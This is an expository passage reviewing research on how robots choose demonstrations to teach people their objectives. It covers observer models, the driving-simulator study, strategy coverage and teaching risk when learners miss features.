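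A soft observer also learns more when the routes differ by more steps. Suppose the direct route has two patches of mud and the ways round are 4 and 8 steps longer than it, instead of 2 and 4. The robot still goes round on the first road and crosses on the second. The exact observer still rules out m = 1 and then m = 5, so it has no reason to prefer either pair of roads. But under each wrong candidate, one of the robot's choices is now two steps worse than the alternative, instead of one, and the soft observer gives m = 3 a probability of 0.77 after two examples, compared with 0.51 for the original pair.

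A teacher with both pairs available would choose a high-stakes road first, because that one road gives m = 3 a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for either of the original roads. The change is greater for the threshold observer with τ = 1.5, which learned nothing from the original roads but now rules out both wrong candidates.

Examples in which the robot's options are almost equally good become less useful in turn. On the road with three patches and a 14-step way round, a robot with m = 3.5 would have saved only half a step by going round. The exact observer rules out m = 3.5 after seeing the robot cross, but at β = 1 the unnormalized soft observer only multiplies that value's probability by 0.61. Teaching the soft observer such a fine distinction takes many examples or a road with much more mud.

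In the driving simulator, teachers with approximate models chose up to eight examples, while the exact teacher chose one. The extra examples added little computing time. Huang first sampled 1,000 candidate objectives and computed the best path for each one in every situation. Each approximate model then took under a minute to produce its examples, including the time spent setting τ or β.

The guarantee for greedy selection still holds for the threshold observer, but the argument behind it doesn't apply to the soft observer, which never eliminates a candidate. One alternative is to plan the whole series of examples. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) does this by simulating the user's belief with Bayesian IRL and planning the demonstrations with a reward that depends on what the user comes to believe.

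### Setting the tolerance and the sharpness

When β is close to 0, every candidate explains every path about equally well, and the observer's beliefs barely move from where they started. As β grows, the soft observer approaches the exact one. (Ties are an exception. A robot with m = 2 would find the two routes on the short-detour road equally good, and the normalized likelihood of each is 1/2, however large β is. The exact observer uses 1 for both.) Most of the change happens within a fairly narrow range. These are the normalized observer's probabilities for m = 3:

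| β | After one pair of examples | After five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The best-fitting values in Baker and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.5 to 5. On the muddy road, that range would run from an observer who has hardly learned anything to one who is nearly certain, although the costs in those experiments are not on quite the same scale as the delivery robot's.

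The row for β = 2 also matches the high-stakes roads, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β therefore means little without a fixed unit of reward. Doubling both of the robot's weights makes its choices look more decisive to a soft observer, but not to the exact one.

Huang and colleagues chose τ and β by reasoning about how people learn, rather than estimating them from people's answers. People can learn from examples, they reasoned, so τ can't be too large, but people don't infer exactly, so it can't be too small. The right value should therefore make several examples worth showing. For each model, they tried the eleven powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept those for which the probability of the true objective rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. From these, they took the value for which the teacher selected the largest number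 of different examples.

On the muddy road, this procedure would rule out β = 0.01, because even ten examples would leave the probability of m = 3 close to its initial 1/3. The procedure is a sensible way to start without data, but it assumes that people benefit from several examples, so the resulting teachers' use of several is no evidence that people need them. Its tenfold steps in β are also very coarse. After two examples on the muddy road, an observer with β = 0.1 has learned almost nothing, one with β = 1 is moderately confident, and one with β = 10 is nearly certain. Errors much smaller than a factor of ten can matter too. In Huang's simulations, learners half as reactive as the teacher assumed learned very little.

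### Scoring whole paths or single moves

The soft likelihoods so far score a path as a whole. Many models score each move separately instead. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of an action a in a state s proportional to

e^(α Q*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking that action and then behaving optimally. The likelihood of a path is the product over its moves. The parameter α plays the role of β, and they describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho and colleagues, uses the same rule but divides by a parameter λ instead of multiplying by it, so a large λ there means an expert who acts almost at random. In Huang and colleagues, a large λ means the opposite.

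Scoring whole paths and scoring individual moves can give different probabilities even when all the paths are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues describe three such routes from A to B, where the first two share an opening stretch and the third is separate from the start. Scoring whole paths gives each route a probability of 1/3. Scoring moves splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the third route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. With move scoring, the probabilities also change on the way back from B to A because the forks come in different places, and the most rewarding path may not be the most probable one. Huang chose whole-path likelihoods because scoring moves favors paths with fewer forks.

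The taxi data also slightly favored whole paths. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the whole-path model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 percent for the model that scored moves. The whole-path model matched at least 90 percent of the driver's route on 53.0 percent of trips, compared with 50.4 percent for the other model. These figures describe how drivers choose routes and don't show how a passenger interprets those routes.

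Scoring moves remains common when a robot must react to a person who is still acting. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses a Boltzmann rule to infer a user's goal from their control inputs, with a reward for progress towards the goal and a penalty for effort. In the muddy road example, which has one fork and two routes, both approaches give the same answer.

### Many versions of the same path

Scoring whole paths has its own weakness, because the normalizer counts near-identical paths separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, even though the person's real choice has hardly changed.

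This distorts what an observer infers from an example. Suppose the short-detour road is wide enough for ten nearly identical tracks round the mud, each 6 steps long, and the robot takes one of them. Under every value of m, the ten tracks share most of the probability, so any one track is unlikely. At β = 1, the normalized observer still gives m = 1 a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.14 when there was only one track. Bobu and colleagues call this under-learning.

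The reverse can happen on the long-detour road, where the observer over-learns from the robot's choice. If there are ten tracks round the mud and the robot crosses the mud instead, it appears to have turned down ten good alternatives. The observer gives m = 1 a probability of 0.73, up from 0.49 with a single track, and the probability of the true value, m = 3, falls from 0.37 to 0.23, even though the robot has done the same thing for the same reason.

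Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each path's weight by how crowded its neighborhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

R(ξ) is the path's reward, and s measures how similar two paths' features are, decreasing along a bell curve as the features differ more. The ten tracks have identical features, so each gets a tenth of its former weight, and together they count as one track. The muddy-road beliefs therefore return to what they were with a single track.

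In a test of the correction, 77 people chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the group shown one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. The other group, of 37 people, also saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and the corrected model predicted 47.5 percent. In fact, 41 percent did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. The group was too small for the test to detect a small error in the corrected model, and the result suggests that adding similar routes may still draw some people to that side.

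The correction doesn't always help. In simulations, inference was most accurate when the model matched the way the paths had been generated, so the Boltzmann model did best on paths generated by its own rule. With a real robot arm, the space of possible motions is too large to sum over, so the program has to estimate the normalizer from a sample. When Bobu and colleagues inferred a person's preferences from a single demonstration in which the arm carried a mug past a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent answers across samples of up to 100 motions. When they pooled demonstrations from all 12 participants, the Boltzmann model was more consistent for the smallest samples. The correction also depends on measuring similarity the way people do. Someone may see passing to the left and passing to the right of an obstacle as quite different, even if the robot's features don't include the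 side.

The people in the grid study were choosing paths, so the results apply to observers only if observers expect a robot to choose as people do. Huang and colleagues' unnormalized rule avoids the problem because it compares the robot's path only with the best path under each candidate, so adding nine more tracks changes nothing. But its likelihoods no longer add up to 1 over the possible paths, so a teacher has to restore the normalizer to predict what the observer expects in a new situation.

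## The driving experiment: do approximate models teach people better?

Different observer models lead a teacher to choose different examples, and finding out which examples teach better requires an experiment with people. Huang and colleagues ran one with 191 participants. Each participant watched a simulated self-driving car handle one or more highway situations, then tried to identify the same car's behavior in new situations.

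### The car and its highway

Every situation has three lanes and one other car. The self-driving car starts in the middle lane, always at the same speed, and has to either merge into the right lane or carry on forward. The other car's lane, distance and speed vary, and it may speed up or slow down along the way. Together with the two goals, these variations make up the simulator's 21,216 situations. Huang counts how many fall into each of four classes:

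| Class | Situations | The car's two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other car is in the lane the car wants | 3,536 | speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking: the other car is ahead in the same lane | 1,768 | stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating: the other car is behind in the same lane | 1,768 | speed up, or change lanes and let it by |
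| Other | 14,144 | merge or drive forward, with no interaction |

Two-thirds of the situations are therefore like the delivery robot's empty road.

The car's objective has five features: closeness to the other car, squared acceleration, squared deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Closeness follows a bell curve stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so ten meters behind a car counts as closer than ten meters to its side. The true weights are −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. The weight on closeness isn't directly comparable to the others, because Huang and colleagues rescaled only the other four features to run from 0 to 1, so −64 doesn't necessarily mean that closeness outweighs everything else. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

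### What the teachers showed

The experiment compared the exact observer with the five approximate observers made by combining the threshold and soft rules with the three distances. The exact teacher showed only one example, and the approximate teachers showed up to eight.

Huang and colleagues first tried every teacher's examples on simulated learners of every kind. Each learner necessarily did best with the examples chosen for it, because its teacher optimizes for that. But the examples from the two physical-distance teachers also worked fairly well for the other learners. Examples that work for many kinds of learner are useful when we don't know how people infer, so this result gave some reason, independent of any human data, to expect physical distance to do well.

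### Scoring the predictions

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant saw the examples from one teacher, in the order the teacher had picked them. At the end, participants answered a control question about what the car's two possible goals had been. Huang and colleagues excluded the 30 people who got it wrong, which left 161, or about 27 per teacher.

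There were six test situations, two each from merging, braking and tailgating. In each pair, the car followed one strategy in the first test and the opposite strategy in the second. Every test offered four paths, two per strategy, so a participant who knew that the car would merge behind, for example, still had to judge how it would do so. Participants picked one path and rated all four from 1 to 7 on how closely they matched the car's style.

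The confidence score for a test is the person's confidence rating, made negative if they chose the wrong path. Someone who is right on half the tests and equally confident each time scores 0 on average. Someone who guesses among the four paths with a confidence of 4 scores −2 on average, since three in four guesses will be wrong.

This score depends on confidence as well as knowledge. A person who guesses with a confidence of 1 averages −0.5, and one who guesses with a confidence of 7 averages −3.5, although neither has learned anything. In principle, a teacher could improve the score just by making people less confident. But Huang and colleagues found similar results for accuracy alone, so lower confidence probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

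### The best model beat the exact one

The threshold observer with physical distance produced the highest scores of the five approximate models, and people taught with it did significantly better than people taught with the exact model (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one, even though people taught with them saw more examples.

Among the approximate models, physical distance did best and lost reward did worst, but the overall effect of the distance measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep considering a wrong objective if its best path would look similar to the one they saw, regardless of the reward that path would earn. They also suggest that people notice more than a car's strategy. For example, two cars can both merge behind another car but give very different impressions if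 one nearly touches that car's bumper.

The threshold rule scored very slightly higher on average than the soft rule, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that people may find it easier to keep track of what is possible than to maintain a whole set of probabilities.

### How much the comparison can bear

Huang and colleagues predicted that allowing for approximate inference would help, but not which model would help most. They then compared the best of the five with the exact model. The best of five groups will often look good by luck, and the p-value of 0.025 isn't adjusted for this. The simplest correction multiplies it by five, giving 0.125. That is arguably too strict, because they had predicted the direction of the difference. Counting only differences in that direction halves the figure to about 0.06,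 which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

A larger problem is that each teacher produced only one series of clips, for only one car, and everyone in a group watched the same series. The experiment therefore compared six series of clips, and a series can be good or bad for reasons that have little to do with the model behind it. The teachers' candidate objectives were a random sample, and another sample might have led the same model to choose different clips. A different car, such as a very timid one, would certainly have led to different clips. With more participants, the experiment would measure more precisely how good each series was, but comparing the models requires several cars and several series per model.

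Tolerance and sharpness were set roughly, so luck also affects the results: a model may have done badly only because its setting was off.

The number of examples also differed between the groups. The exact teacher's single clip could show at most one strategy in one class of situation, while the six tests covered six strategies. Huang and colleagues checked whether more examples went with better scores and found no relationship (r = 0.03). This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation used averages from only a handful of groups, each with one fixed number of examples. Giving the exact teacher as many clips as the others would directly test whether the number of examples mattered.

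The comparison is fairly good evidence that the exact teacher's single example taught people poorly, although an exact observer would have learned everything from it. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold rule with physical distance describes how people infer.

### Against a car that just drives around

Beating the exact teacher would matter little in practice if random examples taught people just as well. Huang and colleagues therefore recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations, the most any teacher had used. The best approximate model scored higher than the random examples, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The exact teacher's single example appeared to do worse than the random ones.

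To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky series, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 random series, ranked them by how much an exact observer would learn from each, and used the middle one. This probably helped little, because in their simulations an exact observer already learned everything from a random series, so many of the 1,000 were probably tied for first place. Ranking them by one of the approximate models would have separated them better.

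The result doesn't show that choosing examples is pointless either. With a little under 30 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a short lesson. The random group also joined later than the others, so if different sorts of people were signing up by then, that would look like a difference between the teachers.

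### People who saw only one strategy

Huang and colleagues then looked at which tests people got right. People tended to do well on a test if they had seen an example of the strategy it called for. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen no example from that class of situation. Someone who has watched the car merge behind another car three times seems to conclude that it always does.

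To measure this, they counted "helpful" examples for each strategy. If the person has seen the strategy, the count is the number of examples of it. Otherwise, it is minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. After three merges behind and none in front, the count is 3 for merging behind and −3 for merging in front. After one of each, it is 1 for both. The average test score rose steeply with this count (r = 0.83).

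The count also helps explain why the number of examples made no difference. A fourth example of merging behind would raise the first count to 4 and lower the second to −4. If scores follow the counts, people lose on one test what they gain on the other.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Each data point is a group's average on one test, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the count predicts any one person's answers. The points also aren't independent, because the same people took all six tests, and a one-sided set of examples pushes two of their counts in opposite directions. Some tests may have been easier, and if most teachers happened to cover those, that would produce part of the correlation. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after seeing the scores it was meant to explain. But Huang, Held and colleagues had already proposed the general idea in *Enabling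 Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a 2016 workshop abstract, where they argued that coverage matters alongside a model of noisy inference.

### Would a good reasoner make the same mistake?

Huang takes the importance of coverage as a sign that people don't generalize perfectly from the car's objective and may partly be learning its behavior directly. But coverage would matter somewhat even for people who do infer the objective, as in the delivery robot example.

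Suppose someone has to predict what the robot will do on the long-detour road, where it crosses the mud. Before seeing any examples, an exact observer gives crossing a probability of 2/3, because a robot with m = 1 or m = 3 would cross and one with m = 5 would go round. After the observer sees the short detour, only m = 3 and m = 5 remain. The probability of the true objective, m = 3, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the probability of crossing, which is the correct prediction, falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

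For a soft observer, repetition makes this worse. With the normalized likelihood and β = 1, the probability of crossing starts at 0.65, then falls to 0.54 after one showing of the short detour and to 0.39 after four. A person who reasoned this way would also do worse after one-sided examples than after none, and worse still with more.

Even so, this observer never becomes convinced that the robot always goes round. The teachers in the driving study also kept giving examples until another one would no longer help their modeled observers. If people inferred as the model assumed, they should have needed few further examples to predict the missing strategy. They predicted it poorly, which suggests that none of the five models was quite right, although this pattern alone can't show what people were doing instead. For example, someone who took the clips for a fair sample of the car's driving would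 also expect it to keep driving as it did in the clips.

### Making the teacher cover every strategy

Whatever the cause, the remedy is to show both strategies. Huang and colleagues added a second term to the quantity the teacher maximizes:

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν · (number of strategies shown at least once)

The first term is the teacher's original target. The weight ν (λ in the conference paper) starts at 0, so at first the teacher chooses examples as before. When no available example would raise the probability by more than a small amount ε, ν switches to 1. Each new strategy is then worth a full point, far more than any remaining gain in probability, so the teacher starts showing the missing strategies. If several situations show the same missing strategy, the teacher chooses the one that is most informative under its observer model.

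On the muddy road, the original two examples already cover both strategies, since the robot goes around the mud in one and crosses it in the other. But suppose the observer had considered only m = 1 and m = 3. An exact observer could then identify the right value from the short detour alone, so the teacher would stop there. A person who saw only that example might well conclude that the robot never crosses mud. With the coverage term, the teacher also shows a road where the robot crosses.

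This remedy needs a list of strategies. Huang and colleagues wrote the rules for their list by hand, which was easy with three lanes and one other car. Huang suggests that a program could instead group similar paths automatically. The list also has to be short. A car in city traffic could do many more than eight things, and showing an example of each might take longer than people are willing to watch.

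### The follow-up with coverage

In the follow-up study, Huang and colleagues recruited 63 more people and kept 53. One group saw examples from the best approximate model with the coverage term. The other saw eight random situations, one for each of the eight strategies in the table. They compared both groups with two earlier ones, which had seen examples from the best model without coverage and random examples without coverage.

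The best model with coverage had the highest average score of the four groups and did significantly better than plain random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples with coverage did not do significantly better than plain ones (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage helps, and that the observer model does too, since coverage alone wasn't enough.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. One group beat the random examples by just enough to count as significant and the other didn't, but the true advantage could easily be the same for both. To show that the observer model adds something to coverage, Huang and colleagues would have to compare the two coverage groups directly, and they don't report that comparison. They acknowledge that the p-value of 0.049 isn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made, and even a mild correction would raise it above 0.05.

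Huang and colleagues report that coverage had a marginal effect across all four groups, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but these figures contain an error. An F value of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.18. Most likely, 1.82 is a t value, because a t of 1.82 does give 0.07, and the matching F would be its square, about 3.3. Huang repeats the figures two years later. The effect isn't significant at the usual level either way, but a p-value of 0.07 would be a reasonable hint of an effect, which 0.18 hardly is.

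Another statistic from the main experiment is inconsistent with the number of participants. The analysis of the three distances lists 163 residual degrees of freedom. That number must be smaller than the number of people analyzed, but only 161 people remained across all six groups. The researchers may have entered the same-strategy group twice, once under the threshold rule and once under the soft rule, because the two rules give the same model for that group. That would make the sample seem slightly larger than it was.

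The tests also favored coverage. Half of them called for each strategy, so anyone who expected the car to stick to one strategy was certain to fail half the tests. On a real highway, this car might merge in front nine times out of ten, and a passenger who expected it always to do so would usually be right. Coverage could therefore help less in everyday riding than it did in the experiment. But the one merge in ten that differs is likely to alarm the passenger, and the purpose of teaching people the car's objective was to prevent such surprises.

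The evidence for coverage is better than the follow-up's p-values suggest, mainly because the pattern in the first set of scores was strong. A teacher can also act on this evidence by showing the car merging both in front and behind, which would do little harm if coverage turns out to matter less than it seemed.

### Later comparisons of observer models

No other group appears to have repeated the driving study with new cars or new examples. In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues write that choosing the right model is key and that their candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate. They then propose a combined model and fit it to the answers they already had.

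Later work has mostly turned to other observer models. Lee and colleagues use a particle filter, a program that represents a person's beliefs by a limited number of candidate weights and revises them after each example and each test answer. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also uses a particle filter, but with a fixed curriculum instead of one that adapts to each learner. Lee and colleagues got mixed results from a teacher that tracked people's likely beliefs. Like the driving study, their results give no reason to expect a more realistic observer model to help in every case.

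In the comparison closest to the driving study, Lage and colleagues used two observer models that differ much more from each other than the driving study's do. One infers rewards, and the other imitates. The imitator does not represent a goal, so in a new situation it predicts whatever the agent did in the most similar situations it has seen. In simulations, examples chosen for one kind of learner generally taught the other kind less well, and often much less well.

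Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people in two settings. One was a nine-by-nine grid with five kinds of square, each worth a different reward. The other was a simulated HIV treatment, in which the agent switched two drugs on or off according to six measurements of the patient. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. They expected people to have more trouble inferring rewards in the treatment task, because the effect of a drug is much harder to foresee than the effect of a step on the grid. In each setting, about half the participants saw examples chosen for the reward-inferring observer and the rest saw examples chosen for the imitator. Everyone then predicted the agent's actions in situations they hadn't seen.

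People seemed to use different methods in the two settings, and choosing examples to suit the method could improve their predictions. This fits the coverage finding. Someone who reasons about rewards can work out that a car will merge in front when the gap is big enough, even without having seen it do so, whereas an imitator needs to see at least one such merge before predicting it.

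## Observers who notice only some features

In every observer model so far, the observer knows the right features and only has to infer their weights. Real viewers may consider fewer features. A passenger may ignore how hard the car brakes, and someone watching the delivery robot may not know that its objective includes anything besides steps and mud.

An observer who notices only some features scores every path by θ̂ · φ̂, where φ̂ is the reduced list of features and θ̂ holds one weight for each. The observer can still update their beliefs with the exact rule, the threshold rule or a soft likelihood. But the robot's full objective is no longer among the candidates, so the best this observer can do is find θ̂*, the true weights of the features they notice.

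### A charger beside the mud

Suppose the delivery robot also earns 3.5 for passing a charger. The robot in Lee and colleagues' 2022 study had the same weights for steps, mud and recharging. On one road, the direct route takes 4 steps through one patch of mud, while the way round takes 8 steps and passes a charger. The direct route scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the way round scores −8 + 3.5 = −4.5, so the robot goes round.

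An exact observer who doesn't notice the charger sees a robot walk four extra steps to avoid one patch of mud. A robot with m = 1 or m = 3 wouldn't do that, so the observer concludes that m = 5. Next, the teacher shows the long-detour road, which has the same two routes but no charger, and the robot crosses the mud. That rules out m = 5, so the observer has no candidate left. A miscount caused this breakdown in the earlier example, but here the observer counted every step correctly and failed because they missed the charger.

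If c is the value of a charger, the first example gives the half-space m + c ≥ 4, but an observer who is blind to chargers misreads it as m ≥ 4. The crossing then gives m ≤ 4, so if m could be any number, this observer would become certain that m is exactly 4.

A soft observer can still infer the wrong objective, even though it doesn't break down. The table gives the normalized observer's probabilities for m = 1, 3 and 5 at β = 1, as the teacher adds one example at a time.

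| Examples so far | Doesn't notice chargers | Knows a charger is worth 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round, past the charger | 0.05, 0.26, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.36, 0.39 |
| Then crosses on the long-detour road | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.39, 0.44, 0.17 |
| Then goes round on the short-detour road | 0.04, 0.42, 0.55 | 0.18, 0.54, 0.28 |

After two examples, the observer who misses chargers can't tell whether m is 3 or 5, and repeating those examples would never settle it because both values explain them equally well. Both observers give m = 3 about the same probability at this point, so a teacher who looked only at the probability of the true value wouldn't notice a problem. The third example helps the observer who knows about chargers but pushes the other further toward m = 5.

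A charger on a road without mud would be much less misleading. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps, but the robot takes a 6-step route that passes a charger. No value of m explains this choice. The two extra steps are equally wasteful under every candidate value of m, so the soft observer's beliefs about mud don't change. A person would probably look for another reason, which is what the teacher wants.

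### How much a missing feature can cost

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) derived a limit on how much a learner's performance can suffer when it notices only some features. The learner watches demonstrations and then has to act well itself. It could be a self-driving car whose sensors miss something human drivers respond to, or a person who hasn't realized that some quantity matters.

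A matrix A represents what the learner notices. If the true features are φ, the learner sees Aφ. Suppose the features are steps, mud and chargers, in that order. A learner who misses chargers has a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A matrix can also represent a learner who can't tell some features apart. If the second row is (0, 1, 1) instead, the learner sees that there is something on the road but can't tell whether it is mud or a charger.

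Some changes in behavior make no difference to what the learner sees. The teaching risk measures how much reward such a change can carry:

ρ(A; θ*) = max θ* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the feature totals, Av = 0 means the learner can't see the change, and θ* has been rescaled to length 1. The result is also the length of the part of θ* that points in directions the learner can't see. It is 0 if the learner sees everything the reward depends on and 1 if the learner sees none of it.

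The delivery robot's weights (−1, −3, 3.5) have a length of about 4.72. If the learner misses only chargers, the risk is 3.5 divided by 4.72, or 0.74.

| What the learner notices | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Steps, mud and chargers | 0 |
| Mud and chargers | 0.21 |
| Steps and chargers | 0.64 |
| Steps and mud | 0.74 |
| Steps, and "something on the road" | 0.97 |
| Steps only | 0.98 |

Confusing mud with chargers is riskier than not seeing chargers at all, because swapping one for the other changes the reward by 6.5 without changing what the learner sees.

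The teaching risk gives a bound on performance. Let μ_T be the teacher's expected feature totals and μ_L the learner's, and suppose that the learner has matched the teacher perfectly as far as it can see. The difference between the two is then an invisible change, so by the definition of ρ:

|θ* · (μ_T − μ_L)| ≤ ρ(A; θ*) · ‖μ_T − μ_L‖

Suppose there are two 8-step routes around the mud, and only one passes a charger. A learner who doesn't notice chargers can't tell the routes apart, but choosing the wrong one loses 3.5. Here the two sides of the bound are equal.

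Haug and colleagues extend the bound to learners who match the teacher only approximately. If the mismatch the learner can see is less than ε, the gap in reward is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; θ*) · D

where σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change that is at right angles to all the invisible ones, and D is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two ways of behaving. More practice at imitation can shrink the first term, but the second stays the same until the learner notices more features.

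They also prove that if the teaching risk is above 0, the truly optimal behavior looks suboptimal under every objective the learner could consider. This is roughly what happened to the exact observer on the muddy roads. The proof assumes that the achievable feature totals form a smooth shape. A handful of separate routes doesn't produce one, which is why m = 4 could remain a candidate. If the risk is small, however, the optimal behavior looks nearly optimal under at least one objective the learner could consider.

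### When the best behavior is a bad lesson

One of Haug and colleagues' examples is a corridor of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from left to right. The robot demonstrates the best policy, which is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells. But the learner notices only whether the robot is in the middle cell, so a learner that copies what it sees could equally go to the left-hand end and alternate between the two worst cells. In the long run, the robot averages 0.75 per move and this learner averages −0.75.

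If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor, the worst possible copy alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbor. The teacher's average drops to 0.25, but the learner's worst case improves to −0.25. A deliberately mediocre demonstration can therefore be safer than a perfect one when the learner misses features.

This would be a strange way to teach a passenger about a car, because anyone who noticed all the features would learn the wrong objective, and even passengers who missed some would later see the car drive differently from the examples. Haug and colleagues' other remedy, telling the learner about a missing feature, is more promising for people.

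### Choosing which feature to reveal

If the teacher could reveal any feature at all, it could reveal the reward function itself and be done. Haug and colleagues rule this out by giving the teacher a fixed list of features it can teach, such as the sensors an engineer could install or quantities simple enough for a person to understand. Their teacher then works greedily:

1. Compute how much each feature on the list would lower the teaching risk.
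2. Reveal the one that lowers it most, which adds a row to A.
3. Let the learner train again on the demonstrations, using its new view.
4. Repeat.

For a learner who notices only steps, revealing mud would lower the risk from 0.98 to 0.74, and revealing chargers would lower it to 0.64. The teacher therefore reveals chargers first.

In simulated grid worlds, this method clearly outperformed revealing features at random. An alternative that simulated the learner's training for every possible feature did slightly better, but it took much longer and required knowing how the learner learns. In small grids with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the greedy teacher usually revealed a valuable cell first. The bound was very conservative, since learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high.

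A weakness of the greedy choice is that it depends on the units used to count each feature. In the muddy road example, if the robot's designers had counted mud in pairs of patches, its weight would be −6 instead of −3, and the teacher would start with mud, even though the robot would behave as before. The teaching risk also doesn't account for how often a feature comes up. The teacher would get the same advice for a city with one charger and mud on every street as for one with a charger on every corner.

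The teacher also has to know which features the learner is missing. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) simulates a teacher who doesn't know this and keeps one model of a learner with all the features, plus one for each feature the learner might lack. The teacher would need four models for the delivery robot.

### Simulated passengers who miss acceleration or turning

Huang tested what happens when the teacher is wrong about which features the observer notices. She took the examples from the driving study, which the teachers had chosen for observers who notice all five of the car's features, and showed them to simulated observers who ignored either acceleration or turning. She always kept closeness to the other car, distance from the goal and deviation from the initial speed, because she considered those fundamental to driving. An observer succeeded if it assigned a high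 probability to the true weights of the remaining four features.

Teaching became much less effective, and almost no series of examples could teach the exact observer. As on the muddy road, the exact observer eliminated the right weights, because a car that didn't care about acceleration would have taken a different path in half of the situations that the teachers had chosen. The proportion was the same for a car that didn't care about turning.

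Many of those differences may have been tiny, because Huang counted two paths as different if the car's state differed at any moment. But the car's strategy also changed in 21 percent of the chosen situations when acceleration was left out, and in 14 percent when turning was left out. In those cases, the observer might expect the car to merge in front and see it merge behind.

These effects are surprisingly large for two features with a weight of only −0.1 each. By Haug and colleagues' measure, ignoring acceleration would carry a teaching risk of about 0.002, or 0.09 if we leave out closeness, whose scale isn't comparable. The two results don't conflict, because the teaching risk limits how much reward a learner can lose, while a passenger needs to know whether the car is about to pull out in front of someone. Two paths with nearly the same reward can differ in that way, so a low teaching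 risk isn't much reassurance when teaching people.

Matching the teacher's model to the observer's way of inferring also no longer guaranteed the best result. The examples chosen with the threshold rule and physical distance were slightly more robust than the others. This makes sense because the rule tolerates small differences in the path, whatever causes them.

### Did people overlook the car's acceleration?

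When the simulated observers ignored acceleration, the examples chosen with the threshold rule and physical distance were the most effective, and these had also taught real people best. Huang takes the match as a sign that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too. They watched the car from above in short video clips, and she notes that acceleration would have been much more obvious in a driving simulator that let them feel it.

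The explanation is plausible, but the match is weak evidence for it. The same examples were already among the most robust when the simulated observers noticed every feature, so they might have worked best with real people for that reason alone. A direct test would be to show people pairs of clips that differ only in how sharply the car brakes and ask which car brakes more sharply. If they can't tell, no choice of examples will teach them the weight on acceleration from video.

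Huang also tried the reverse case, where the observer considers a feature that the car ignores. She removed acceleration or turning from the car's objective, had the teachers choose new examples, and showed them to observers who still considered all five features. Teaching worked about as well as it had with matching features. Unlike in the previous case, the observer's candidates still include the true objective, with a weight of 0 on the extra feature, so a correct example can't rule it out.

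However, her measure accepted any weight on the extra feature, as long as the trade-offs among the other four were right. Someone who learned the right penalty for mud but also believed that the delivery robot incurs a penalty of 3 for crossing a puddle would count as perfectly taught. They would then wrongly expect the robot to walk round puddles. Huang acknowledges that in practice we may not be equally happy with all the beliefs the measure accepts.

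### Selective attention in human learning

Psychologists have good evidence that people learn about some features at the expense of others. *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015) starts from the problem that learning by trial and error becomes very slow when there are many features. Its brain-imaging results suggest that a network of attention-related regions selects the relevant features and revises the selection as people learn.

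A follow-up study by Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, used eye tracking and brain imaging to measure which features people attended to. The stimuli had three dimensions, only one of which mattered for reward at any given time. Attention affected both how people valued their options when choosing and how they updated those values afterwards. The second effect is the important one for teaching, because people may learn little about a feature they ignore during an example.

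Later eye-tracking work in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* is consistent with a two-stage process, in which people first identify the relevant dimensions and then attend to the features within them that predict reward.

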